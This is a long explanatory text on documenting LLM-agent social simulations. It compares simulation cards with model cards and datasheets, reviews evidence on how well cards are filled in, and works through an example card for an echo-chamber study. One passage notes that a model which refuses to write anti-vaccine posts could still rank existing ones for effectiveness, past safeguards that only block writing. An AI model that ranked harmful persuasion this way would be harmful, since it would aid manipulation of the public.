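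Accuracy can also differ by group. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes of 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. The researchers also propose a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which shows whether a model matches human answers equally well for different groups. All five models fell below a four-fifths threshold on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. A simulation card could report a ratio like this in one line.

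### Imitating a particular person

An agent can also play one real individual. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes these "digital twins", which researchers build from a person's earlier survey answers, interviews and other personal information. The 1,052 participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to be simulated this way and can withdraw, but someone who builds a twin from a person's public posts may not ask for that person's consent.

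An accurate twin of a real person could reveal opinions that the person chose to keep private, while an inaccurate one attributes opinions to them that they don't hold. Inaccuracy is probably the more common problem at present. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which twins varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and individual twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they modeled. Researchers should state on the card that nobody may quote a twin as evidence of what the real person thinks.

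### Dual use

A technology has dual use if the same capability can serve helpful and harmful ends. In an example from Luo and colleagues, emergency planners could use a simulated crowd at a large event to find blocked exits, and an attacker could use it to find where an attack would do the most damage. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services or more effective deportations, and improving its accuracy would help with both.

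*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants. According to Bickley, an economist who wrote about the study, the researchers also tested whether the model could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set, and safeguards that only block requests to write harmful text would not prevent this.

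GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This is a serious flaw in a forecast, but it matters little to a propagandist, who needs to know only which message works best. Listing poor accuracy as a limitation on a card therefore doesn't address misuse.

Even weak predictions may be useful at scale. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, agents scored 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) at predicting how Serbian participants would react to posts. The method needs no training data and little technical skill, so one person could run thousands of agents.

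Zhou and colleagues considered some of these risks in the paper that introduced the 2024 card. They discourage people from creating manipulative agents, warn that human-like systems can encourage over-reliance, and release their data under a licence meant to prevent misuse. All three points would have fitted under the card's empty heading.

### Can a card enforce the 2026 preconditions?

In their April 2026 workshop paper, Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations of whole populations that inform policy:

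- Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.
- Do not simulate populations without their participation.
- Do not simulate without accountability.

As written, these are hard to check, but each comes with more detailed requirements.

Past discrimination affects the data that developers would use to test a simulation. For example, if officials routinely rejected one group's housing applications, its members may have stopped applying. A simulation could match those records perfectly and wrongly suggest that the group doesn't want housing. Luo and colleagues therefore require developers to test the simulation against what communities report, calibrate it with data that those communities helped to produce, and describe the differences within each group that it cannot capture. If developers cannot do this, they should exclude the group and state the exclusion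 prominently. A reader can check whether a card names the community reports and lists the excluded groups, but cannot tell from it whether a minister will treat a result as neutral.

Participation is harder to judge. Luo and colleagues want communities to help choose the scenarios, behavioural assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model, not just comment on finished results. Describing one decision that participants changed, with the versions before and after, would be more convincing evidence than a list of meetings, which would show only that people met. The paper doesn't specify who can speak for a population of millions, so developers should also state on the card how they chose the participants.

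Luo and colleagues go too far when they count every divergence between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. Members of a community disagree, and people can be wrong about their own behaviour or change their answers within two weeks, as in Park and colleagues' retest. A better rule would be to list and explain each divergence.

Accountability is the easiest ethical consideration to turn into questions. Developers can state who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios, who validated it, whether the commissioner controlled the validation, and how an affected person can challenge the result. The COVID-19 project would have a mixed record. Salesforce obtained an outside review of ethics and human rights, but commissioned it itself. Its post mentions no independent test of accuracy or formal way for affected people to object.

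A completed card gives a journalist, a court or a community group specific statements to investigate, though it can't prove that any of these answers is true. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish "development and deployment reports" and to update them with new uses of the simulation, including failures. A card written once for a journal article would not cover these later developments.

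### Sub-fields for the blank heading

The following eight sub-fields would turn the 2024 card's empty heading into a usable entry. The right-hand column gives the source of each idea.

| Sub-field | What researchers record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People portrayed | Each group or real person that an agent plays, and whether a label, name, interview or other text conveys the identity | Wang and colleagues |
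| Accuracy by group | Comparison with human data for each group, including variety within it and gaps between groups; otherwise "not checked" | Chen and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Built-in bias | Assumptions that favour or disadvantage anyone, whether they are deliberate, and any changes from the documented version | Salesforce, Foundation card |
| Consent | What real people agreed to, who can access their data and how they can withdraw | Park and colleagues |
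| Uses ruled out | Decisions that the results should not inform, and groups that the data cannot represent | Salesforce, COVID-19 post |
| Misuse | Who could use an accurate version to cause harm, whom it would hurt, and which restrictions apply to code and data | Luo and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Participation | Who took part, how the developers chose them, at what stage they joined and one decision they changed; otherwise "nobody" | Luo and colleagues |
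| Responsibility | Who commissioned, designed and validated the simulation, how to object, and the date of the last update | Luo and colleagues |

Not every simulation needs all eight lines. The naming game's agents have no persona and choose between two letters, so "no group portrayed" would answer several of them. The GUIDE-LLM panel made ethics optional partly for this kind of reason. But researchers should have to write "not applicable" and explain why, since a blank could also mean that nobody thought about it.

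More is at stake in a simulation of the rule that would make marketplace sellers publish their lowest prices. Under "People portrayed", the researchers might write that agents have ages and occupations but no ethnicity. Under "Misuse", they could note that a company might use the simulated sellers to find the lowest offer that people short of money will accept. Under "Participation", they might report that six sellers reviewed the scenarios and added one in which the seller must pay rent by Friday. If "Accuracy by group" then says "not checked", the marketplace's managers would know that nobody had tested whether the simulation represents those sellers correctly, and they could consult some of those sellers before adopting the rule.

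## How simulation cards compare with model cards and datasheets

The empty ethics heading on the 2024 simulation card probably comes from the model card, which inspired Zhou and colleagues. The model card's one-page summary also lists "Ethical Considerations" with nothing underneath. The paper that introduced model cards has questions for that heading in its main text, but the simulation card includes none of them. Comparing the fields shows several other omissions like this, and some useful additions.

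### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each trained model. The proposal was partly a response to commercial face recognition software that had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. Developers use the card to report results for separate groups of people, because an average score can hide such failures.

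The right-hand column below comes from the researchers' own example, a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What developers record | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type, licence and contact, so that readers can match known faults to a version | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended Use | What the model is for, who should use it and what it is unsuitable for | Finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotions |
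| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the developers tested | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting not tested |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Four error rates with 95% intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test data and the reasons for choosing them | Photos of celebrities |
| Training Data | The same details for the training data, or at least how groups are represented | Other photos from the same collection |
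| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Many older men labelled as smiling were not |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures; the developers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | Gender recorded only as male or not male |

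### The seven parts of a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their format from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. *Communications of the ACM* published the final version in 2021. The datasheet has more than 50 questions in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made the dataset, who they are and who paid for it.
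- **Composition:** what each record represents, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether anyone could identify the people in it. Readers need this to judge whether the data suit their task.
- **Collection process:** how, when and by whom, including pay, consent and ethical review.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data for other uses.
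- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, what else they could do and what they should avoid.
- **Distribution:** who can get the data, and under what licence or restrictions.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators should read all the datasheet questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. An early draft of the datasheet had a section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid it when Gebru and colleagues tried the questions with them. The researchers therefore moved its questions into the stages of work where each problem arises. A simulation card could do the same by putting questions about consent next to those about human involvement, and questions about misuse next to those about intended use.

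### What the simulation card kept, dropped and added

| Subject | Model card | Datasheet | 2024 Social Simulation Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, date, version, licence | Model Details | Motivation, Distribution | Dropped |
| Suitable uses | Intended Use | Uses | Kept |
| Unsuitable uses | Intended Use | Uses | Dropped |
| Conditions that could change the result | Factors | Partly, under Composition | Dropped |
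| Choice of measures | Metrics | None | Kept, with separate fields for human likeness, goals and norms |
| Uncertainty | Metrics | Errors and noise, under Composition | Dropped |
| Test data | Evaluation Data | The whole datasheet, if the dataset is for testing | Dropped |
| Training data | Training Data | The whole datasheet, if the dataset is for training | Dropped |
| Results by group | Quantitative Analyses | None | Dropped |
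| Ethics | Ethical Considerations | Spread over several parts | Heading kept, questions dropped |
| Caveats | Caveats and Recommendations | Composition, Uses | Heading kept, questions dropped |
| Maintenance | Version and contact only | Maintenance | Dropped |
| What agents know about each other | None | None | Added |
| How many agents interact | None | None | Added |
| Human involvement | None | Collection process | Added |

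The additions make sense, since a smile detector doesn't interact with other agents, so its card doesn't need to cover what one agent hides from another. Some of the omissions are also reasonable. Researchers who use a company's model usually can't describe its training data, so they can only link to the company's documentation. Maintenance matters much less for a finished experiment than for a simulator that other people will download.

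The simulation card's omission of unsuitable uses is harder to defend. A model card has a place to list tasks that people might wrongly give the model, such as judging emotions from smiles. The simulation card replaces this with "Other potential use cases", which encourages researchers to list more uses without ruling any out.

The most serious omission is probably the Factors section. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list the factors likely to matter and the factors they tested, and to explain any difference. For the sale of Ana's chair, the likely factors might be the model, the format of the persona, the turn order and the parser. If the researchers had tested only the first two, readers could see from the lists that the turn order and the parser were untested.

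Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of factors. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired many White women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. Results for single factors can also mislead in simulations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the effect of writing GPT-5.2's persona as a table depended on the opponent.

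### Why a simulation needs its own document

People who download the same version of the smile detector get the same model, and they can test it on the same photos, each of which has a correct answer. A dataset usually stays the same too, so its creators can count the records and list the errors. A simulation combines a model, a population of agents, rules for interaction and an environment, and it produces new data in every run. An agent's decision in a given run, such as whether Ana sells the chair, has no correct answer to check it against.

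Documenting each component well is therefore not enough. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, note that a component may behave differently once it is part of a larger system, and suggest that organisations document both the component and the system. A model card for GPT-5.2 could be accurate and still omit that agents built on the model cooperate far less when their personas are written as bullet points instead of prose.

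For datasets that change constantly, Gebru and colleagues suggest giving the number of records per second instead of a total. The equivalent for a simulation would be the number of agents, steps and runs. But Salesforce argued that simulators need documentation even more than datasets do, because a simulator's users can also change the rules and generate a different kind of data.

### How the three documents can link

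Model cards and data cards together address uncertainty about the model and the data, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes documentation. A simulation card can cover what happens when agents interact and link to those cards for the rest.

The simulation card for Ana and Ben would describe the personas, the private price limits, the turn order, the parser and the number of runs. It would link to the model card for the exact version of each language model used, including any model used as a judge. If the researchers released the conversations, a datasheet would explain what each record contains and which records had unreadable replies. If they built Ana from interviews with real sellers, those interviews would need their own datasheet.

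The version in the link matters because a model can change a lot under the same name. Mitchell and colleagues' second example card compares two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Links also fail when a company retires a model, so *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* includes an item on what researchers plan to do afterwards.

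Most datasheet questions suit simulated conversations well. For example, one asks whether the relationships between records are explicit, and the creators could explain that all the turns in one conversation depend on each other. The question of whether the dataset relates to people fits less well, because creators who answer no may skip the questions about consent. Ana is not a person, so a researcher could truthfully answer no even if her persona came from a real seller's interview. For simulations, the question should also cover the people whose data or identities the agents use.

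A datasheet is also useful to anyone who trains a new model on the conversations, because the model can pick up bad habits from them, as the agents that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on SCRIPT conversations did. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models influenced theirs, for example through generated training data. A datasheet for the SCRIPT conversations should state that one model wrote both sides with full information, and the new model's card should repeat this.

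### Do developers complete these documents?

The best evidence on how developers fill in model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where they share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. The models with cards made up about 43% of the total but accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section on 74.3% of the cards, limitations on 17.4%, evaluation on 15.4% and environmental impact on 2.0%.

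Model cards have become more common since then. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 450,000 cards for 750,000 models, or 60%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had cards, and that the median card was 238 words long. By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a card, according to Chae and colleagues.

Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which appears to use the same data, gives more detail. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 54,448 had no substantive information in it, and removing duplicates from the rest left 2,672. The 96% figure therefore seems to count sections without substantive information as copies. By these numbers, only about 9,700 of 450,000 cards, or 2%, had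 anything substantive on risks.

Several other studies found a similar pattern:

- In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), researchers read cards by hand and found no information about evaluation on about 74% of them.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards. More than 90% included the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings).
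- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scores 97,940 machine-readable records that software generated from Hugging Face pages. On average, they contained 19.5% of the expected model-card information. The software may have missed details in ordinary prose.

Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in the documentation of 75.2% of the top 500 models. They searched for keywords, so this figure can count models whose documentation only gives a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Such warnings often don't describe the test or the conditions that produced the harmful output.

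Downloads had almost no relationship with the number of governance-related keywords in these 500 cards (R² below 0.01), so popularity doesn't explain which cards are thorough. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Qwen. Liang and colleagues found longer cards among the top 100 models, but they compared them with all the models on the site.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that dataset creators most often completed the part on uses and least often the parts on collection and processing. A simulation card would have the same gap if it fully described the intended use but left out the parser.

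### Do they change what people do?

Liang and colleagues tested this by writing cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared weekly downloads for three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models as controls:

effect = change for models with new cards − change for control models

In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the controls did not change significantly. In the first batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls, an estimated effect of about −0.2 percentage points. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday could have hidden an effect in the first batch, but they uploaded the cards for the two batches in the weeks of November 7 and 14, so the three weeks after each upload included the holiday. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that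 cards increase downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of benefit, because a good card should persuade some people not to use the model.

Rao and colleagues built software that drafts a risk report listing possible harms for each use of a model, with ways to reduce them. In one study, 74% of 50 developers preferred the report to an ordinary model card for a task about hiring. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for work in the media industry. Those with the new report gave better reasons and were more cautious. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a better document helps in a short exercise.

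Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. In one study they cite, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, though people without it often noticed the same concerns when a researcher asked. Both groups had trouble turning their concerns into a plan.

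### How the simulation documents compare

| Document | Purpose | Length | Main reader | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Social Simulation Card | Summarise a simulation's design, use and measures | One page, with 13 fields and two empty headings | Other researchers | None found for the card; the experiment shows that information asymmetry affects results |
| Salesforce's cards | Explain a simulator's assumptions and limits | Eight sections for Foundation | People who might run the code | None found |
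| ODD+LLM | Let another team rebuild a simulation | 50 items in the simplest case | Modellers | A review shows what papers omit; no test yet of whether the format helps people rebuild a simulation |
| EASE configuration files | Run a simulation and record its settings | As long as the settings require | Software, and researchers who use it | Researchers swapped single components and saw which ones changed the result |
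| GUIDE-LLM | Set a minimum for behavioural studies | 14 core items, or about a page | Reviewers and readers of papers | Agreement among 80 experts; a few completed forms |
| Audit Card | Test whether a claim survives changes to the design | Five steps for each claim, plus extra runs | Anyone deciding whether to believe the claim | An audit found that the format of a persona could overturn a claim |

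The evidence is most convincing for the Audit Card and the configuration files, because using them can produce new results, but they also take the most work. The other documents mainly collect what researchers already know, so their value depends on whether someone reads them and acts differently. Nobody seems to have tested this for simulations. A simple way to do so would be to give two groups of reviewers the same paper, include a completed card for only one group, and count how many planted faults each group finds.

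Different readers also need different documents. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which many non-technical people couldn't identify a model's basic purpose after reading its documentation. A marketplace manager is unlikely to read 50 items about prompts and parsers. Separate documents for every reader would take longer to write and could contradict each other. A one-page card in plain language, with links to the technical record, seems the best compromise.

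### Are cards just box-ticking?

A researcher in a hurry could complete any of these forms without revealing much. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners under time pressure copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions unanswered. Some wrongly state that bias is irrelevant to their work. The people who write the documents often get little credit, while other teams get most of the benefit. A few practitioners worry that a list of ethical concerns will give readers a false sense of security.

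Figures from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* support the objection. In a snapshot up to 2022, 4,546 cards had a section on risks, and 8% of those sections had no risk information. In the 2024 snapshot, 64,116 cards had such a section, and 85% of the sections had no substantive information. Templates that insert the heading automatically could explain much of this. The number of cards with real content more than doubled, from about 4,200 to 9,700, but it grew far more slowly than the number of cards overall.

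The objection is much weaker for fields with specific, checkable answers. An entry such as "30 runs" is useful however reluctantly it was written, while sincerity doesn't make "results may not generalise" useful. In their GUIDE-LLM form, Huang and Lee acknowledge that they don't report the models' parameter counts. The form for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* lists one model as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that would soon be ambiguous, but also gives the version date, March 27, 2025. These entries took little effort and would help anyone repeating the work.

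Automation could make it easier to write accurate entries, but Gebru and colleagues oppose it for datasheets because they want creators to reflect on their choices. Liang and colleagues found that model-building software had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections. They welcomed this, since the software tracks emissions that few developers would otherwise report. The two views are compatible if software records the settings and people explain their reasons. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people write themselves are the most likely to go out of date. Outdated entries are a bigger problem for a simulator in continuous use than for a finished experiment.

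Requiring cards would probably produce more of them, but also more empty text unless somebody checked the entries. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they recommend outside audits as well. If a simulation's configuration files and logs were saved, a reviewer could do a quick basic check by comparing three entries with them, such as the model version, the number of runs and the rate of unreadable replies.

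## A completed card for an echo-chamber simulation

The 2024 card came without a completed example. The example below is for a simulated social network that Ye and colleagues studied alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma. It uses Zhou and colleagues' five headings, plus fields that the earlier cases showed to be necessary. It is an illustration made for this reference, and Ye and colleagues neither wrote nor checked it.

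Ye and colleagues introduced the simulation in their position paper and tested it further in the follow-up. In the card, "not reported" means the information is not in either paper or its appendices. Some of it may be in butterfly-effect-sim, the public code repository named in the position paper.

### How the simulation works

The simulation has 100 agents, who discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI systems more strongly. Each agent has a short bio, a follower count and a view on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The agents' views and the links between them don't change during a run. An agent has about eight neighbours on average, but a few, called hubs, have many more.

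A run lasts 15 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The program activates each agent with a probability of 0.3, so about 30 agents act.
2. It shows each active agent up to five recent posts from that agent's neighbours.
3. The agent writes a post, reposts something, replies to something or stays silent.
4. The program records each repost or reply as an interaction between two agents.

A run therefore involves about 450 decisions, and the 30 runs in each condition involve about 13,500 in total. There are no interactions in the first round because nobody has posted anything yet.

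### The card

Asterisks mark fields that are not on the 2024 card.

#### Simulation Details

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Single or multi-agent simulation | 100 agents, with a separate prompt for every decision |
| Information asymmetry among agents | Agents see their own profile, their number of neighbours, the round number, and neighbours' recent posts with author IDs. They do not see other agents' bios or views. Whether a repost includes the original text: not reported |
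| Agent type | Prompted language model; persona in bullet points by default |
| Modalities | Text only; replies in JSON |
| Humans in the loop | None reported |
| Simulation platform | The researchers' own code; version not reported |
| Targeted domain | Social media posts in English about one political issue |
| Other features | Fixed views and links; the prompt has no record of the agent's own earlier posts |
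| Model and settings* | Main model GPT-5.2, with three others for comparison; temperature 0.3; top-p 0.95 (only the likeliest tokens, up to 95% of the total probability). Dated version, access dates and reasoning effort: not reported |
| Network* | About 400 links. Number of different networks per condition: not reported, but the description suggests one |
| From reply to action* | If an agent reposts or replies to something outside its feed, the program records a post or silence instead. Treatment of unreadable replies and failure rate: not reported |
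| Runs* | 30 per condition, with different random seeds |

The entry on information asymmetry matters here because agents can't look up who shares their view and have to infer it from what their neighbours write. An agent that posts a vague remark may attract replies from both sides, so the results depend partly on how clearly the model expresses each agent's assigned view.

The prompt doesn't mention echo chambers, but it has a list headed "Simulation rules" and includes the total number of rounds. The agents therefore have good reason to treat the situation as artificial.

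#### Intended Use

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary use | Testing how much the results of a social simulation depend on its design |
| Other potential uses | Comparing how different language models choose whom to answer |
| Claim* | Agents with fixed views form an echo-chamber-like pattern of interaction over 15 rounds |
| Claim level* | Not reported; exploratory seems the highest level the evidence can support |
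| Unsuitable uses* | Forecasting public opinion on AI regulation; choosing a feed for a real platform |

The claim comes from Ye and colleagues, who audited it in the follow-up. The entries for claim level and unsuitable uses are judgements made for this card, based mainly on the lack of any comparison with real users.

#### Metrics

The fidelity entry is "none" because neither paper compares the interactions with those of people. Goal metrics do not apply because the agents have no goals. The prompt instructs agents not to invent facts, but neither paper reports how often they invented them, so the entry for social norms is also empty.

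Ye and colleagues instead measure the pattern of interactions in two ways. Both divide the agents into those who oppose stronger regulation, those who are undecided and those who support it. The **same-group edge ratio** is the share of all reposts and replies that link two agents in the same group. **Stance assortativity** compares this share with what would happen by chance:

stance assortativity = (actual same-group share − chance share) ÷ (1 − chance share)

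The chance share depends on how many interactions each group makes and receives. If there are only two groups, equally large, active and popular, half of all interactions would be within a group by chance. If the actual share is 60%, assortativity is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A value of 0 means agents interact as if views made no difference, and 1 means they interact only within their group.

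The table gives the position paper's results for GPT-5.2, with 95% intervals in brackets where available. Homophily is the tendency for linked agents to start with similar views.

| What changed | Condition | Stance assortativity | Same-group edge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting homophily | Low | 0.142 | 0.462 (0.454–0.470) |
| | Medium | 0.247 | 0.542 (0.534–0.551) |
| | High | 0.287 | 0.538 (0.522–0.553) |
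| Who occupies the hubs | Opponents of regulation | No significant difference between hub conditions | 0.690 (0.672–0.707) |
| | Supporters of regulation | | 0.759 (0.739–0.779) |
| Feed size | 5 posts | 0.247 | 0.542 |
| | 10 posts | 0.277 | 0.568 |

**Starting homophily.** The researchers changed homophily by swapping the ends of pairs of links, so every agent kept the same number of neighbours. Assortativity rose at each step, and all the differences were statistically significant. The same-group edge ratio rose only from low to medium.

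Ye and colleagues describe 0.5 as the threshold above which most interactions stay within a group rather than cross group lines. But 0.5 is the share expected by chance only when there are two balanced groups. With three equally large and active groups, a third of interactions would be within a group by chance.

A reader can estimate the real chance share by rearranging the formula, assuming that both measures use the same three groups, as they do in the follow-up:

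chance share = (same-group edge ratio − assortativity) ÷ (1 − assortativity)

This gives about 0.37 for the low-homophily network, 0.39 for the medium one and 0.35 for the high one. Even in the low-homophily network, agents interacted within their own group more than chance would predict (46% compared with 37%). Higher homophily strengthened this existing pattern, so crossing 0.5 shouldn't be taken as the point where an echo chamber appears.

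It is also unclear how much the agents contributed. They can only answer their neighbours, so in a network where similar agents are linked, even an agent that picked a visible post at random would often answer someone with the same view. The researchers don't report results for such an agent. Comparing the network's homophily with that of the interactions doesn't answer the question either, because the researchers measured the first on the five-point scale and the second with three groups.

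**Hub assignment.** The choice of hubs changed the same-group edge ratio but did not significantly change assortativity. One explanation is that hubs receive more replies whatever their views. Suppose 60 agents support regulation, 40 oppose it, and all of them reply without regard to views. If the hubs are supporters and supporters receive 80% of replies, the same-group edge ratio is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. If the hubs are opponents and supporters receive only 40%, the ratio is 48%. Assortativity corrects for this difference in who receives replies, so it is the better measure for the hub test.

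All four hub conditions, including one with randomly assigned hubs, have ratios of about 0.69 or more. The medium network has a ratio of only 0.542, although the researchers adjusted the hub networks to the same range of homophily. Neither paper explains the gap. If each condition used a single network, peculiarities of those networks could be responsible. The hub analysis may instead have left out undecided agents, which would raise the ratio. Until someone has checked the code, the hub conditions are best compared only with each other.

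**Feed size.** Showing agents ten posts instead of five slightly increased both measures in the position paper. The effect disappeared in the follow-up, which tested the same model with the same number of runs.

| Change, with GPT-5.2 | Assortativity, position paper | Assortativity, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Feed from 5 to 10 posts | +0.030 | +0.001 (n.s.) |
| Activation probability from 0.3 to 0.5 | n.s. | +0.068 |
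| Visible history from 2 to 4 rounds | n.s. | −0.009 (n.s.) |
| Persona from bullet points to prose | not tested | −0.194 |

The estimated effect of feed size fell from 0.030 in the first paper to 0.001 in the follow-up, whose 95% interval, from −0.018 to 0.021, excludes the earlier estimate. The papers use different statistical tests, but that can't explain the drop. The effect of activation probability went from not significant to clearly positive. A card that cited only one of the papers would mislead readers about which settings matter.

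Results from the other models don't resolve the disagreement. In the follow-up, a higher activation probability increased assortativity in all four models, and a longer visible history increased it in all but GPT-5.2. The largest effect of feed size was 0.015, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

#### Ethical Considerations

| Sub-field* | Entry |
|---|---|
| People portrayed | Social media users with short bios; personal characteristics in the bios not reported |
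| Accuracy by group | Not checked |
| Built-in bias | Number of agents with each view not reported |
| Consent | Source of the bios not reported; consent matters if any came from real accounts |
| Uses ruled out | Ye and colleagues require separate validation before anyone generalises to human behaviour |
| Misuse | Someone could adapt the hub test to find which accounts to take over to isolate one side of a debate |
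| Participation | None reported |
| Responsibility | Four named researchers; no procedure for objections reported |

The risks seem low, since the agents are anonymous and the topic is fairly ordinary. But the source of the bios is still worth stating. If the researchers had a model invent them, the consent entry could be "not applicable".

#### Caveats and Recommendations

The main caveat is that the agents' views are fixed. In a real social network, people with the same opinion may end up talking to each other because they choose to answer people they already agree with, or because they come to agree with the people they talk to. The second can't happen in this simulation because the prompt forbids agents to change their views. Each reply includes a field for the agent's updated view, but the agent must repeat its old view there.

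Fixing the agents' views is a sensible simplification, because any increase in assortativity must then come from who interacts with whom, and the researchers don't have to separate choice from persuasion. But the simulation therefore can't show whether echo chambers make people more extreme, or whether meeting the other side makes them more moderate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave changes of opinion to future work. A suitable conclusion would be "agents interacted with agents who shared their view more often than chance predicts". "Agents became polarised" would be wrong, even though the position paper calls its measures "polarization metrics".

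The program also counts an angry reply and an approving repost equally, so low assortativity could mean that the two sides are having a friendly discussion or insulting each other. Separate figures for replies and reposts would help distinguish these cases. Because agents cannot unfollow anyone, the simulation leaves out one of the most obvious ways people avoid opposing views.

The persona's format is another serious caveat. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the bullet points as prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but interacted with the same author in only 55.1% of decisions. The 55.1% figure somewhat exaggerates the change because it counts a decision as a mismatch even when the agent interacted with nobody in either version. Still, the share of interactions with other groups rose by 5.15 percentage points, and assortativity fell by 0.194. If assortativity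 started near the 0.247 in the position paper, this drop would leave it close to the level expected by chance.

The two versions differ in how they state the agent's view as well as in layout. The bullet points use a number with a key, and the prose uses words such as "strongly oppose". The number may make the view more prominent or affect the model in some other way. Testing bullet points that describe the view in words would show which difference matters. Gemini's assortativity also fell with prose, by 0.035, while the changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were not significant.

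Ye and colleagues applied their own Audit Card to the simulation and reached an "Inconclusive" verdict. The measures had changed, but nobody had specified how high they must be to indicate an echo chamber. Anyone who repeats the study should therefore set a minimum assortativity before the first run. It would also help to use several networks per condition and include agents that pick posts at random.

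### Entries for interpretation

Some entries on this card change what a reader can conclude. Without the entry on fixed views, a reader could easily take the study as evidence that social media makes people more extreme. The low-homophily network would seem to have no echo chamber if the card left out the chance share.

The persona format belongs in this group too. Rewriting the persona reduced GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.194, while the difference between low and high homophily was 0.145. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different papers, but a reader who knows both would be much less confident that network structure matters most.

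If each level of homophily had only one network, the 30 runs could reliably show that those three networks produced different results, but not that homophily caused the difference. The networks may also differ in other ways, such as which agents are linked to the hubs. Thirty networks with one run each would give better evidence of homophily's effect for the same number of model calls.

Readers may also disagree with how the changes are classified. Ye and colleagues treat activation probability and feed size as context-irrelevant for this claim, so an effect from changing either would suggest that the result depends on how they built the simulation. But some people post much more often than others, and platforms decide how many posts to show. A reader interested in platform design could therefore treat these effects as findings about echo chambers. The card should give the classification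 alongside the result so that readers can judge it themselves.

### Entries for reproduction

Other entries mainly help a second team rebuild the simulation. They include the top-p value, the random seeds, the names of the JSON fields and the exact method of generating the network. Most readers can skip them, since knowing that top-p was 0.95 wouldn't change their opinion of the result.

These details still need to be exact. The fourth action is "DO NOTHING" in the position paper's main text but "SILENT" in the prompt, and the parser accepts only "SILENT". A programmer who worked from the main text could write a parser that rejects every silent agent's response. The program might then record some other action, making the agents appear more talkative than they were.

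An entry can move from one group to the other when somebody tests it. Before the follow-up, the bullet points would have looked like a programming detail. Temperature still looks like one, because neither paper reports an echo-chamber test at another temperature. Such entries can stay in the linked technical record unless a test shows that they affect the conclusion.

### Entries that could not be filled

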